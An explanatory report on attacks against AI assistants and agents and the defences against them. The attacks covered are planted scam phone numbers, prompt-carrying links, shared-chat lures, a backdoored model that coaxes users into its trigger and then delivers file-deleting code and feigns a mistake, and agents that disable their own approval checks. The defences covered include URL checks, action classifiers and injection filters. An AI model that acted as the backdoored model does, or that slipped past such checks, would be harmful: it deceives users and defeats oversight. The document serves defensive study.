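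Hannon and Rivlin had both tried the company's own channels first. The usual advice to take phone numbers only from the official website or app is good, but it would not have helped either of them much. People who search for a support number have often run out of better options, so they are very glad when a stranger picks up at once and offers to fix the problem.

The Points Guy's columnist, Michelle Couch-Friedman, got scam numbers from Google's AI in her own searches. AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, recommended a "Primary US escalation line" for the airline Swiss that came from the hacked website of a fertility clinic. For Royal Caribbean, it showed the real number beside a false one from a hacked US government health website. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* reports that a false Expedia number came from spam hosted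 on Google's own domain. Rutgers University deleted the fraudulent files on its site after Couch-Friedman sent it the links, but traces of them stayed in search results for days and in some cases weeks.

Several campaigns target people other than travellers. Graphika found PDFs on 14 probably compromised websites that advertised false support numbers for payment services such as Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Some people who found these numbers wanted to report a fraud, so the scammers could defraud them again.

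### How large the problem is

In September 2026 three Israeli researchers reported active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). The attackers put emojis and unusual characters inside the phone numbers, so the numbers get past filters but an AI can still read them. Some of the call centres help with the caller's problem but charge far more than the official fee, so some victims may never realise that they called the wrong place.

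IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* identifies the researchers' firm as Vigilance Security and cautions that the count of 374 companies is the firm's own and that the full scale is still unknown. The count measures how many brands scammers have targeted, not how many wrong answers chatbots gave or how many people fell victim.

None of these investigations measured how often an assistant gives out a scammer's number. The closest figure comes from *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, in which the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI models 178 questions about brands. Many of the wrong numbers may be outdated or belong to another department, so the 36% error rate is weak evidence about fraud. It does suggest that the models are unreliable on phone numbers even when nobody is attacking them.

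Asking a second assistant to confirm a support number is a poor check, and a worse one if both assistants have read the same planted pages. Willison (2024) recorded a case from that year in which a man found a suspicious number for Facebook support through Google and asked Meta's own assistant whether it was genuine. The assistant said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. Willison calls the answer a "total hallucination", meaning that the model made it up.

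### Why the number is convincing, and who could stop it

Someone reading ordinary search results might wonder why a fertility clinic was publishing an airline's phone number. An AI answer shows the number first and names the clinic, if at all, in a reference that few people open. Couch-Friedman writes that anyone who opened the PDF on the government health site would have recognised it as spam, and that the scammers hope nobody will open it. Graphika makes a similar point about an AI Overview that mixed a scam number with legitimate guidance. Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio compares the process to laundering in Security Boulevard's article.

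These explanations are plausible, but they are the opinions of people who work on fraud and search, none of whom tested whether callers trust a number more when an AI supplies it. Many people also believed the false numbers in ordinary search results.

Google told The Washington Post that it had acted on several of the false numbers and was working on rarer queries. According to The Indian Express' *Fake customer care numbers may appear in Google AI Overviews, warns report*, Google had added safeguards by early 2026 but still encouraged people to check numbers with further searches. When the Israeli researchers reported their findings, Google ruled that misleading AI answers fell outside its vulnerability reward programme, and OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary between queries.

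OpenAI has a point that such answers are hard to reproduce, and Gizmodo had the same difficulty. This makes the answers harder to investigate, but no safer. If an assistant gave a scam number once in a hundred requests, most testers would see nothing wrong, but many people could still end up calling the scammers.

Blumenthal and Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, told The Washington Post that Google already has databases of vetted business information and should take phone numbers only from them. Ray would also stop showing AI Overviews for such searches. Relying on the databases seems the most promising remedy, because Google would not have to judge whether a particular web page is honest. They would cover large airlines and banks well, but would be less reliable for obscure businesses.

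Telephone companies can do little to stop these calls. Dagens PS's *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer* describes Swedish rules, in force since 1 August 2026, that require operators to stop fraudulent calls from hijacked numbers. These rules apply when the fraudster calls the victim, so they don't stop a call that the victim makes. Reverse attacks on social networks got around filters on unsolicited contact in a similar way. The fraudster may then ask the caller to install a legitimate remote-control program such as AnyDesk or TeamViewer, which antivirus software would not normally block.

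### Links that carry a prompt, and shared chats

A fraudster can also write the prompt that a user sends. Some assistants accept a prompt in a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the message box already filled in. Some services send the prompt as soon as the page loads. Website owners use these links for buttons that offer to summarise an article with AI. The visitor sees the button's label, but the prompt behind it can contain anything the site's owner likes.

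A malicious prompt might request the promised summary and then add other instructions. If the assistant can read the user's mailbox, the attacker can instruct it to find certain data there and open a web address that contains the data, as in the leak that Yang and colleagues demonstrated. If the assistant has a long-term memory, the attacker can instruct it to remember that a certain company is trustworthy, which may affect its recommendations weeks later.

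The request looks ordinary to the service because it comes from the user's browser with the user's login. The software then places it in the conversation as the user's message. Screening tool results doesn't catch it, because no tool returned it. Training the model to put its user first doesn't help either, as with MCP sampling and the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome.

The service can tell that the text arrived in a link. It could therefore leave the prompt in the box until the user presses send, or withhold access to mail and memory until the user confirms the request. The first measure depends on people reading a prompt they expected to be routine. The second is more reliable but makes legitimate links less convenient.

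Attackers can use shared chats to exploit trust in an AI assistant, including among people who may not be using it. ChatGPT and some other services let a user publish a conversation as a web page on the service's own domain. An attacker can steer a conversation until it contains what looks like a helpful guide, for example to freeing disk space, with a harmful command among the steps. The attacker then publishes the page and promotes it to people searching for help with that problem. A reader sees a well-known AI company's address, trusts the instructions, and pastes the command into their own computer.

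The service can observe even less of this attack than of one that uses a prefilled prompt, because the reader only opens a public page and the command runs on a machine the service cannot access. Checking the web address exposes most phishing sites, but here it makes the page look safe because the address is genuine. If the service lets users share part of a conversation, the page may also omit the earlier messages in which the attacker told the assistant what to write.

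People do follow such steps. Sophos found AI-themed websites that walked visitors through running a Windows command. They followed the style of a scam known as ClickFix, in which a page tells people to run a command to fix a supposed problem. The sites used an AI brand as bait and had look-alike domains. An attacker using a shared chat would not need to imitate the brand's site.

### A compromised model that invites the user

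*The Invitation Trap* describes an assistant with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays inactive until a certain trigger appears. The attacker usually supplies the trigger or waits for someone to type it, but in this attack the model persuades its user to type it.

Suppose a user asks for a script that converts some files. The model writes a correct one, then adds that a certain software library would make it more elegant. The name of that library is the trigger. If the user asks for the improved version, the model supplies one containing a harmful line, which deletes files in the main test. If the user asks why the library is better, the model argues for it and offers the improved version again. If the user changes the subject, the model answers normally and makes a new suggestion. If the user notices the harmful line and complains, the model apologises,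 calls it a mistake and promises not to repeat it.

The attacker must first plant this behaviour, either by poisoning the model's training data or by adding hidden material to its prompt or to the documents it retrieves. After that, the attacker does not have to be present. The experiments planted the behaviour through the prompt, using eight worked examples that showed the model when to attack and when not to. Someone who offers a chatbot built on another company's model could easily do this, but a scammer who can only post reviews on Yelp could not.

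The headline success rate is 73.1%, for coding tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model. It is the product of two results:

P(user accepts) × P(model delivers the harm, given acceptance) = 0.789 × 0.927 ≈ 0.731

The corresponding rates were 73.9% for health advice and 81.8% for drafting laws. Among the simulated coding users, 78.9% mentioned the trigger when the model suggested it, compared with only 22.0% without the suggestion.

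The second number in the product is more reliable than the first, which comes from conversations in which a language model played the user with one of three personalities. All of the "susceptible novices" accepted, but their instructions described them as insecure about their skills and said they rarely ignored suggestions. The "skeptical experts" accepted more often (79.1%) than the "neutral generalists" (57.6%), which the paper presents as a sign of how persuasive the attack is. The experts may instead have accepted more often because they were instructed to accept after a plausible justification, and the attacking model was instructed to provide one.

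No real people took part in a trial, but the paper includes a check against WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In 2,958 conversations where ChatGPT had made a specific suggestion, nearly half of the users took it up. Using that rate instead of 78.9% would lower the joint success rate to roughly 46%. These users were also responding to harmless suggestions, and it's impossible to tell from the logs how many of them would have run the resulting code without reading it.

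Attack success depended heavily on which of the seven models was tested. These ranged from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.1. Success fell steeply between the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 8-billion one, which was apparently too weak to follow the plan. Qwen-3.5-Plus recognised the file deletion as malicious, and nearly half of the attacks on it failed. But attacks with less obvious harm succeeded far more often. The model inserted an endless loop in 85.3% of cases and gave disinformation in 98.0%.

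GPT-5.1 resisted the attack. In the few cases where its reasoning was visible, it followed the examples up to the harmful line, then left that line out. It was the only closed model tested, so other commercial models may do better or worse. The result also applies only to a backdoor planted through the prompt. Poisoning a model's training might remove the caution that protected GPT-5.1, but the experiments did not test this.

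### Comparing the attacks

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Whom the victim trusts | Who performs the harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False support number | Text on public pages that an assistant is likely to find | The assistant or search engine, then the person who answers the phone | The user, who pays or discloses data during the call |
| Link with a prompt | A link or button that the user clicks | The site with the button, and the assistant it opens | The assistant, in the user's own session |
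| Shared chat | A published conversation and a way to bring readers to it | The AI company whose name is on the page | The user, who runs the command |
| Compromised model | The model's training, prompt or retrieved documents | The assistant | The user, who runs the code or follows the advice |

Planting a false support number requires the least access, which probably explains why this method accounts for the documented losses. The scammer doesn't need to know which assistant people use, and one planted number can reach users of several assistants. But an assistant may find the company's real number and give that instead. Few criminals can compromise a model, but those who do avoid this problem because the model writes the whole answer and can adapt to what the user says.

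The last column matters most when choosing a defence, and its entry can change with the product. If a chatbot writes a script that deletes files, the user has to run it. A coding agent with command-line access would run the same script itself, so the deletion would be a tool call that a check could stop.

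## The case for controlling what the agent does

Checks on tool calls are attractive mainly because they can stop a deletion without identifying who persuaded the agent to attempt it. OpenAI argued for them in March 2026. Many companies use an "AI firewall", a program between the agent and the outside world that tries to sort malicious inputs from ordinary ones. According to OpenAI, such filters usually miss well-developed attacks. Recognising a manipulative message is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

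OpenAI cites an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email about a company restructuring listed routine tasks for the recipient, then claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had permission to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about the new employee process. To catch this email reliably, a filter would need information that a new employee might also lack, such as whether the company had such a system and who could use it.

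OpenAI therefore assumes that some manipulation will succeed and tries to limit the harm. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie, for instance by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived, and others make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some lies to work anyway, so the payment system caps each customer's refunds, whatever the worker believes. OpenAI advises developers to give an agent the same controls that a person in its position should work under.

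The comparison with a gullible worker works better for money than for private data. A company can decide in advance how much refund fraud it can afford, but a leaked medical file has no obvious equivalent of a $50 refund limit, so the control usually has to be a yes-or-no decision about whether the agent may send the file out. The same hostile page can also deceive thousands of agents, so losses that a company could absorb from one worker may add up.

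OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis to decide where the limits belong. A developer lists the agent's sources and sinks, then looks for paths from a source to a sink. An agent that reads strangers' web pages (a source) and can send email (a sink) has such a path. The developer can break the path at either end, but an agent that reads nothing from outside is rarely useful, so developers usually put the check at the sink.

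### Safe Url

OpenAI applies this reasoning to web addresses in a check called Safe Url. It targets leaks like the one Yang and colleagues demonstrated, in which a web address carried the victim's date of birth. Such a leak can happen without the agent visibly opening a page, because loading an image or previewing a link also sends an address.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not a sufficient defence. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also raise so many false alarms that people might learn to click through them.

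Safe Url checks the exact address rather than the reputation of the site:

1. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that goes through the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for exactly the same address in that record.
3. If it finds a match, the agent opens the page.
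4. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. Safe Url therefore doesn't need to recognise private data, unlike a filter that searches outgoing text for card numbers or passwords. An attacker can get round such a filter by having the agent scramble the data, but an address containing a scrambled password is still one that the crawler has never seen. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches in its Deep Research tool and to bookmarks in Atlas.

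The security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that, as he understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address the user typed as safe for that session. He reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI introduced a first version of the check that December, but he found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps did not have it. He considers the current version a significant improvement, although small amounts of data can still leak through addresses that are already public. The check protects only features whose developers remember to use it.

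OpenAI claims only that, with Safe Url, the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address of something it fetches. The check doesn't establish that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. A fraudulent refund page passes as easily as the airline's own page if the crawler has recorded it. A genuine link to the user's booking is likely to fail, since it may contain a booking reference that keeps it out of the public record.

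There is some independent evidence that ChatGPT's defences work as a whole. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested injections designed to make a model send out a secret. The model available through the API leaked it in up to 100% of trials, while the ChatGPT product leaked it in none of 48 valid trials. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they didn't attribute the difference to any particular safeguard.

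### Limiting what the agent can reach

A simpler control is to give the agent only the data and tools its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, explains it with the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, so removing any one should stop the theft. For example, an email assistant could see only part of the inbox, read only messages from trusted senders, or send only to approved recipients.

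The brief also describes one-time access to sensitive information and a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Zenity's attack on Atlas needed a logged-in WhatsApp session, so a logged-out agent could not have sent those messages. But many people want an agent because it can use their accounts. One-time access is also awkward for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

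Sandboxes apply the same principle to software by running a program in an isolated environment that restricts which files it can open and which servers it can contact. ChatGPT runs the small applications it creates for users in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent. But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that developers have to configure each new capability, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

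The strictest of these controls available to ordinary users is probably the optional setting described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables agent mode, Deep Research and file downloads. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, thought it looked "really good". OpenAI intends it for people who handle sensitive data and says it's not for everyone. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, and an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

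OpenAI's advice to administrators about Lockdown Mode usefully refines source-and-sink analysis. Reading from a trusted app is a fairly safe sink because it changes nothing an attacker could observe, though it can supply the data they want to steal. Writing to an app is riskier, and the risk depends on who can see the result. For example, a note that may be harmless in a private file could deliver the data to an outsider if the agent writes it in a shared document.

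### Rules for each tool call

Fixed limits have to suit every task an agent might do, so they are often broader than any one task needs. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates new rules for each task. Before the agent calls any tool, the underlying model reads the user's request and drafts a list of the websites, files and commands the task needs. The user can edit the list before confirming it. The organisation's own rules, such as a ban on opening stored passwords, override anything in the list that conflicts with them.

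ClawGuard then extracts the relevant parts of every tool call, such as the command, the file path and the destination, and compares each with a list of forbidden patterns and a list of permitted ones. It blocks the call if any part is forbidden and allows it if every part is permitted. Otherwise, it asks the user. It also asks the user about commands that look disguised, for instance because they contain encoded text.

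In the worked example, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary to a reports folder. The task's rules allow the agent to fetch pages from the blog and write to that folder, but not to run system commands. The third post contains an injected instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server, and the agent tries to obey. ClawGuard blocks the attempt under both the task's rules, which exclude system commands, and the standing rules, which protect the folder containing the key. The agent then saves the summary.

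In this design, the model drafts the rules before the agent reads any web page, so a hostile page cannot influence them. Poisoned tool descriptions still could, unless the software also keeps them out of the prompt while the model drafts the rules.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard in the OpenClaw agent with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against instructions planted in web pages and local files, the models did well without help, preventing at least 92.78% of attacks on every benchmark. ClawGuard raised this to 99% or more. It made a much larger difference when the attack was in a skill file or an MCP tool:

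| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attacks prevented without ClawGuard | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skill files | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox | MCP tools | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools | 75.86% | 94.21% |

Models varied widely around these averages. On SkillInject, ClawGuard raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25.00% to 77.38%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 97.62% and had little room to improve. Weaker models also drafted less precise rules. When Zhao and colleagues tested suspicious skills from a public repository, most of the remaining failures occurred with these models, which sometimes treated malicious behaviour as part of the task.

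How much usefulness the agent loses depends on how often it may ask for approval. When every request was refused, the agent kept 87.4% of its original performance on harmless tasks, and with up to three approvals per task it kept 95.1%. The loss was largest on web tasks, where the agent kept 78.5% without approvals and 91.7% with them, because these tasks take it to a wider variety of sites. Token use rose by about 5%.

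Zhao and colleagues automatically refused every request for approval in their security tests. The results therefore apply to the setup behind the 87.4% figure, not the one behind the higher 95.1% figure, where a person can approve up to three actions. With approvals allowed, security also depends on whether that person notices a bad action, which they did not test.

Six SkillInject attacks got past ClawGuard on GPT-5.4, and the same six also got past it on the other models. In one of them, a skill for reviewing websites told the agent to give environmentally friendly sites a high score without reviewing them. The resulting review is dishonest, but the agent makes no suspicious tool call to produce it.

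### Checking whether an action fits the task

Some checks assess the meaning of an action rather than matching it against a list. Supervisor, the defence module that Wu and colleagues built against AgentBait, intercepts each risky action and makes two comparisons. It first compares the page with the agent's background information. If that information includes the address the agent should write to at a company, for example, Supervisor looks for a misspelt version of it.

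The second comparison is between the action and the user's request. At the start, Supervisor sets two limits based on what the task permits. One limits the type of action, on a scale from browsing, through risky clicks such as downloads, to submitting or changing content. The other limits how sensitive the information can be, from ordinary text, through personal information such as a phone number, to sensitive identifiers such as a card number. Supervisor blocks any action that exceeds either limit. A language model has to interpret the action first, because agents often log both downloads and harmless links as a "click".

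Supervisor reduced the success rate of AgentBait attacks by 78.1% on average. This is a relative reduction. Applied to the original average of 67.5%, it gives

67.5% × (1 − 0.781) ≈ 14.8%

so roughly one attack in seven still worked. Tasks took 7.7% longer, and the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. AGrail, an earlier defence that also checks individual actions, reduced attacks by 63.9%, and the agents completed only 72.4% of harmless tasks with it. The choice of model inside Supervisor hardly mattered. On a sample of 100 tasks, the success rate stayed between 16.6% and 18.2% with seven different models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.

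The test favoured Supervisor in one respect, because every AgentBait attack by definition contradicts either the agent's background information or the user's request, the two things Supervisor checks. The 78.1% therefore doesn't cover the convincing refund form, which falls outside that definition. Wu and colleagues also leave open how well Supervisor would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

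Even within the definition, Supervisor made some understandable mistakes. When a user said only "complete the form", it treated personal data as acceptable and let the agent fill in a malicious field. It classified an office address as ordinary text. It also missed an advertised discount on Apple products, although according to the background information, authorised sellers never discounted them.

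Anthropic uses a different kind of action check in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results so that text on a hostile page cannot reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, because the reasoning that led the agent to a dangerous action might also persuade the classifier to approve it.

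The classifier runs a quick yes-or-no filter, then a slower assessment of whatever the filter flagged. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions from Anthropic's own staff. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, with no attacker involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

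Supervisor reads the page and can detect that it contradicts the facts, but the attacker wrote that page and may be able to mislead Supervisor as well. Anthropic's classifier avoids this risk by not reading the page, so it cannot determine whether a value in a tool call came from a reliable source or a hostile one. Provenance-based checks are designed to close that gap.

Trajectory Labs, an independent company, tested such protections at Anthropic's request in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode also scans tool results for injections, and only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about the action check itself. The figures for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. With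 GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded in Auto-review, a more restrictive permission mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

### Asking the user

Many action checks leave unclear cases to the user, who knows what they wanted. This works only if users read what they approve, and the best evidence so far suggests that most of them don't.

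Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's performance did not change.

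Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them, and developers might take more care with their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for bias in the set-up to explain.

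Behaviour outside the study is harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, because most are harmless. A more revealing figure is the 62% of users who have turned off the requests entirely at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands.

People do seem to pay attention to some questions. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often do so because the plan is poor rather than dangerous, but they must at least have read it. Plans come up less often than single commands and are easier to judge, which suggests that a product should ask rarely and about things the user understands. Safe Url comes close to this when it shows the user the information the agent is about to send out.

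Asking more clearly would not solve every problem. If the assistant in the airline example asks whether to submit the booking details on a refund page, even an attentive user will probably say yes, because the user wants the refund and has no more reason than the assistant to suspect the site. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some forms of confirmation may create only the "illusion of oversight". In this case the user might also be blamed for approving the submission.

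### Too loose or too obstructive

Critics of action checks can argue that any rule will be either too loose to stop attacks or too strict for useful work, and much of the evidence supports them. Lockdown Mode protects data by turning off many of the features that make an agent useful. ClawGuard reduced the agent's performance on web tasks by more than a fifth when nobody could approve exceptions. People then loosen the rules themselves. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let system commands run without approval. Almost all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

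Defenders of action checks reply that people can inspect, test and repair a rule. Willison (2026) describes an example in Claude's chat assistant, which has a tool for opening web pages. Anthropic allowed the tool to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, a restriction similar to Safe Url. The researcher Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and he used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer.

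Willison reports that Anthropic closed the gap by removing the tool's ability to follow such links. The mistake was in one permission, and fixing it did not require making the model better at recognising lies. However, the fix also made the tool less useful, because following links is a large part of browsing.

Another argument in the reply is that a rule doesn't have to guess what anyone intends. This is true of a spending cap, a list of approved recipients or Safe Url's comparison of addresses, but Supervisor and Anthropic's classifier both have to infer what the user would accept. ClawGuard combines the two approaches, using a model to guess what the task needs and ordinary software to enforce the guess. So not every action check has the advantages of firm rules, though judging a single proposed action is still easier for a model than judging whether a whole web page is honest.

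A firm rule also must be kept where the agent can't change it. The attack on GitHub Copilot's settings file worked because the agent could turn off the approval requirement for its own actions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends placing such controls outside the agent's reasoning, where no text in its context can override them. ClawGuard's standing rules forbid the agent to modify its own configuration.

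### The airline example again

Outcome (c), in which the assistant emails the user's files to a stranger, is close to an ideal case for these controls. Least privilege would prevent it before any check ran, because the assistant may need the booking confirmation to find a support number and request a refund, but it doesn't need the user's other files or the ability to email strangers. A general-purpose assistant with permanent access to everything would not have this protection.

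If the assistant does have that access, a list of approved recipients would block the message because the stranger isn't on it. ClawGuard's rules for a refund probably wouldn't mention email to an unknown address, so ClawGuard would block the call or ask the user. Supervisor should find that sending private files exceeds what the request permits. A classifier like Anthropic's wouldn't receive the hostile page as input, but it could still flag the email because nothing in the user's messages explains why a refund requires sending files to a stranger.

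Safe Url and a spending cap would not help, because the data leaves by email and no money moves. A sandbox might keep the assistant away from files on the computer, but not from documents in a connected online account. Asking for confirmation would work if the request named the recipient and the files, and if the user had not already approved fifty other requests that day.

The fraudulent refund form in outcome (b) is much harder to block, because submitting it looks like part of the agent's job. A rule to stop it would have to identify the airline's real website. A payment cap could limit the loss if the form also required a fee, but the booking details would still reach the fraudster.

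## The case for screening what the agent reads

Inbound screening examines the page containing the fraudulent refund form as soon as it arrives, before the model reads it, while an action check does not examine the form until the assistant is about to submit it.

Hostile content that never reaches the model cannot distort its plan, memory or answer. An action check can stop a bad plan only once the plan produces a tool call, so it has nothing to examine when the assistant gives the user a false support number. The emails that MemGhost wrote did their damage inside the agent's own memory, which many action checks would not count as an outside system. Tool results can be screened before the model sees them because ordinary software, not the model, adds them to the prompt and always has the text first.

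Blocking a bad action also doesn't get the user's work done. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) point out in *SPILLWAY* that a model that has read an injection keeps trying to carry it out and neglects the user's task. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, office and workplace-chat tasks while its tool results contain injected instructions. With the small model Qwen3-8B, their action check alone stopped every attack. Adding a cleaner that removed injected text before the model read it raised the share of travel tasks completed under attack from 24.3% to 34.3%, and the gain on the chat tasks was about as large.

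The difference was larger when the injected text imitated the hidden markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. With ROPE, a defence that mostly blocks the attacker's calls after the hijacked agent proposes them, the agent completed about 16% of its tasks. The system built by Lim and colleagues removes the forged markers before the agent reads them, and the agent completed 42.1% of the office tasks and 33.3% of the chat tasks.

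The first of these results overstates how well the cleaner works, because one of the cleaner's rules matches the exact template of AgentDojo's standard attack. The result shows how much cleaning helps when it works, but not how often it would work on a new attack.

### A gate for tool results

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, calls the checkpoint a "tool-result boundary gate". The gate intercepts the raw result and runs it through several detectors, which sort anything suspicious into families of attack. The gate then applies the operator's policy for that family or tool, which can be to block the result, pass it on with a warning, or quote it in a way that marks it as data.

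Munirathinam claims credit for "naming, not invention", and lists four projects that built such a gate between April and July 2026. ClawGuard is a loose fit on the list, since it mainly checks the agent's tool calls. Munirathinam also develops prompt-shield, an open-source product that includes such a gate.

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring LLM applications the way a security team monitors a company's computers, continuously and on the expectation that some attacks will succeed. They divide an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final answer, and propose what to record at each one. For a tool result, the software would record whether the result has the expected fields, whether it has shifted from data to instructions, and where it sits in the prompt, since models tend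 to follow whatever comes last. They would also monitor the stage at which a server lists its tools, because a check on tool results alone would miss poisoned tool descriptions. Theirs is a position paper, and it does not test the design.

### Marking content and checking its format

The mildest form of screening leaves the content alone and labels it. The software puts delimiters around each tool result and adds an instruction for the model to treat everything between them as data. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) supports doing at least this much. Perplexity hired the security company to test its Comet browser before launch, and the testers found four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. They traced the flaws to the browser's failure to treat outside content as untrusted.

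Marking doesn't achieve much by itself. Across three models, Lim and colleagues found that it lowered attack success from 30.5% to 28.3%, while the agents completed almost as many harmless tasks as before. The label works only if the model acts on it, and an attacker can write text that looks like a label. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, a researcher earned $90,000 for a web page that imitated messages from the browsing tool in Muse, Meta's agent, and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta reports that its classifiers now detect the original page and 100 variations, but it has not published the equally important figure of how often they flag harmless pages.

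A format check can reject a tool's result for having the wrong form, whatever the text says. If a tool should answer yes or no but returns a paragraph, something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues would look for unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized strings. Ordinary code can check for these without understanding the text, so an attacker's instructions in the text cannot sway it. The check works for temperatures, dates and account balances, but is of little use for a web page or the body of an email, where the expected format is just text.

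Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, apply format checks to a wider range of results. Before the agent calls a tool, their software prompts the model to specify what data the tool should return, in what format, and within what limits. An age, for example, should be a number from 0 to 120. When the result arrives, a model extracts only the data that fits. If the agent needs someone's email address, the tool may also return a phone number, a description and comments. The extraction step keeps these extra fields, any of which could contain an attacker's instruction, from reaching the agent.

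### Classifying content

A classifier is usually a small model that scores each tool result for signs of an injection, and the software drops any result that scores above a threshold. This is the easiest defence to add because it requires no change to the agent or its main model.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers on the text an agent actually receives. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with no attacker present, so every result was harmless. Depending on the classifier, false alarms ranged from none to over 90% of results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the AgentDojo results. Since a task usually involves several results and one false alarm can stop it, this classifier would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, gave its highest score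 to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

Liu then set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless results, and counted how many injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of those in BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on complete BIPIA inputs. A classifier from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms at its default setting, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. The classifiers seem to recognise the kind of text they were trained on more than injections in general. Liu advises developers to test classifiers on their own agent's tool results, and treats these detection rates as upper limits because nobody had designed the attacks to defeat a particular classifier.

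Giving the screen the user's request did not solve the problem. Liu showed two general-purpose models the request alongside each tool result and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something else. They caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised classifiers. Both models were small, and a larger one might do better.

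Fixed patterns have a different weakness, which is that they miss many of the subtler attacks. Munirathinam tested the pattern-matching part of prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three collections, and it caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in each. The detection rate depended much more on the type of attack than on the collection. The patterns caught about 99% of attempts to steal data and about 92% of explicit orders to override earlier instructions, but only about 37% of injections that read like ordinary requests. Adding a detector for reworded attacks raised the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. It wrongly flagged text such as a request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

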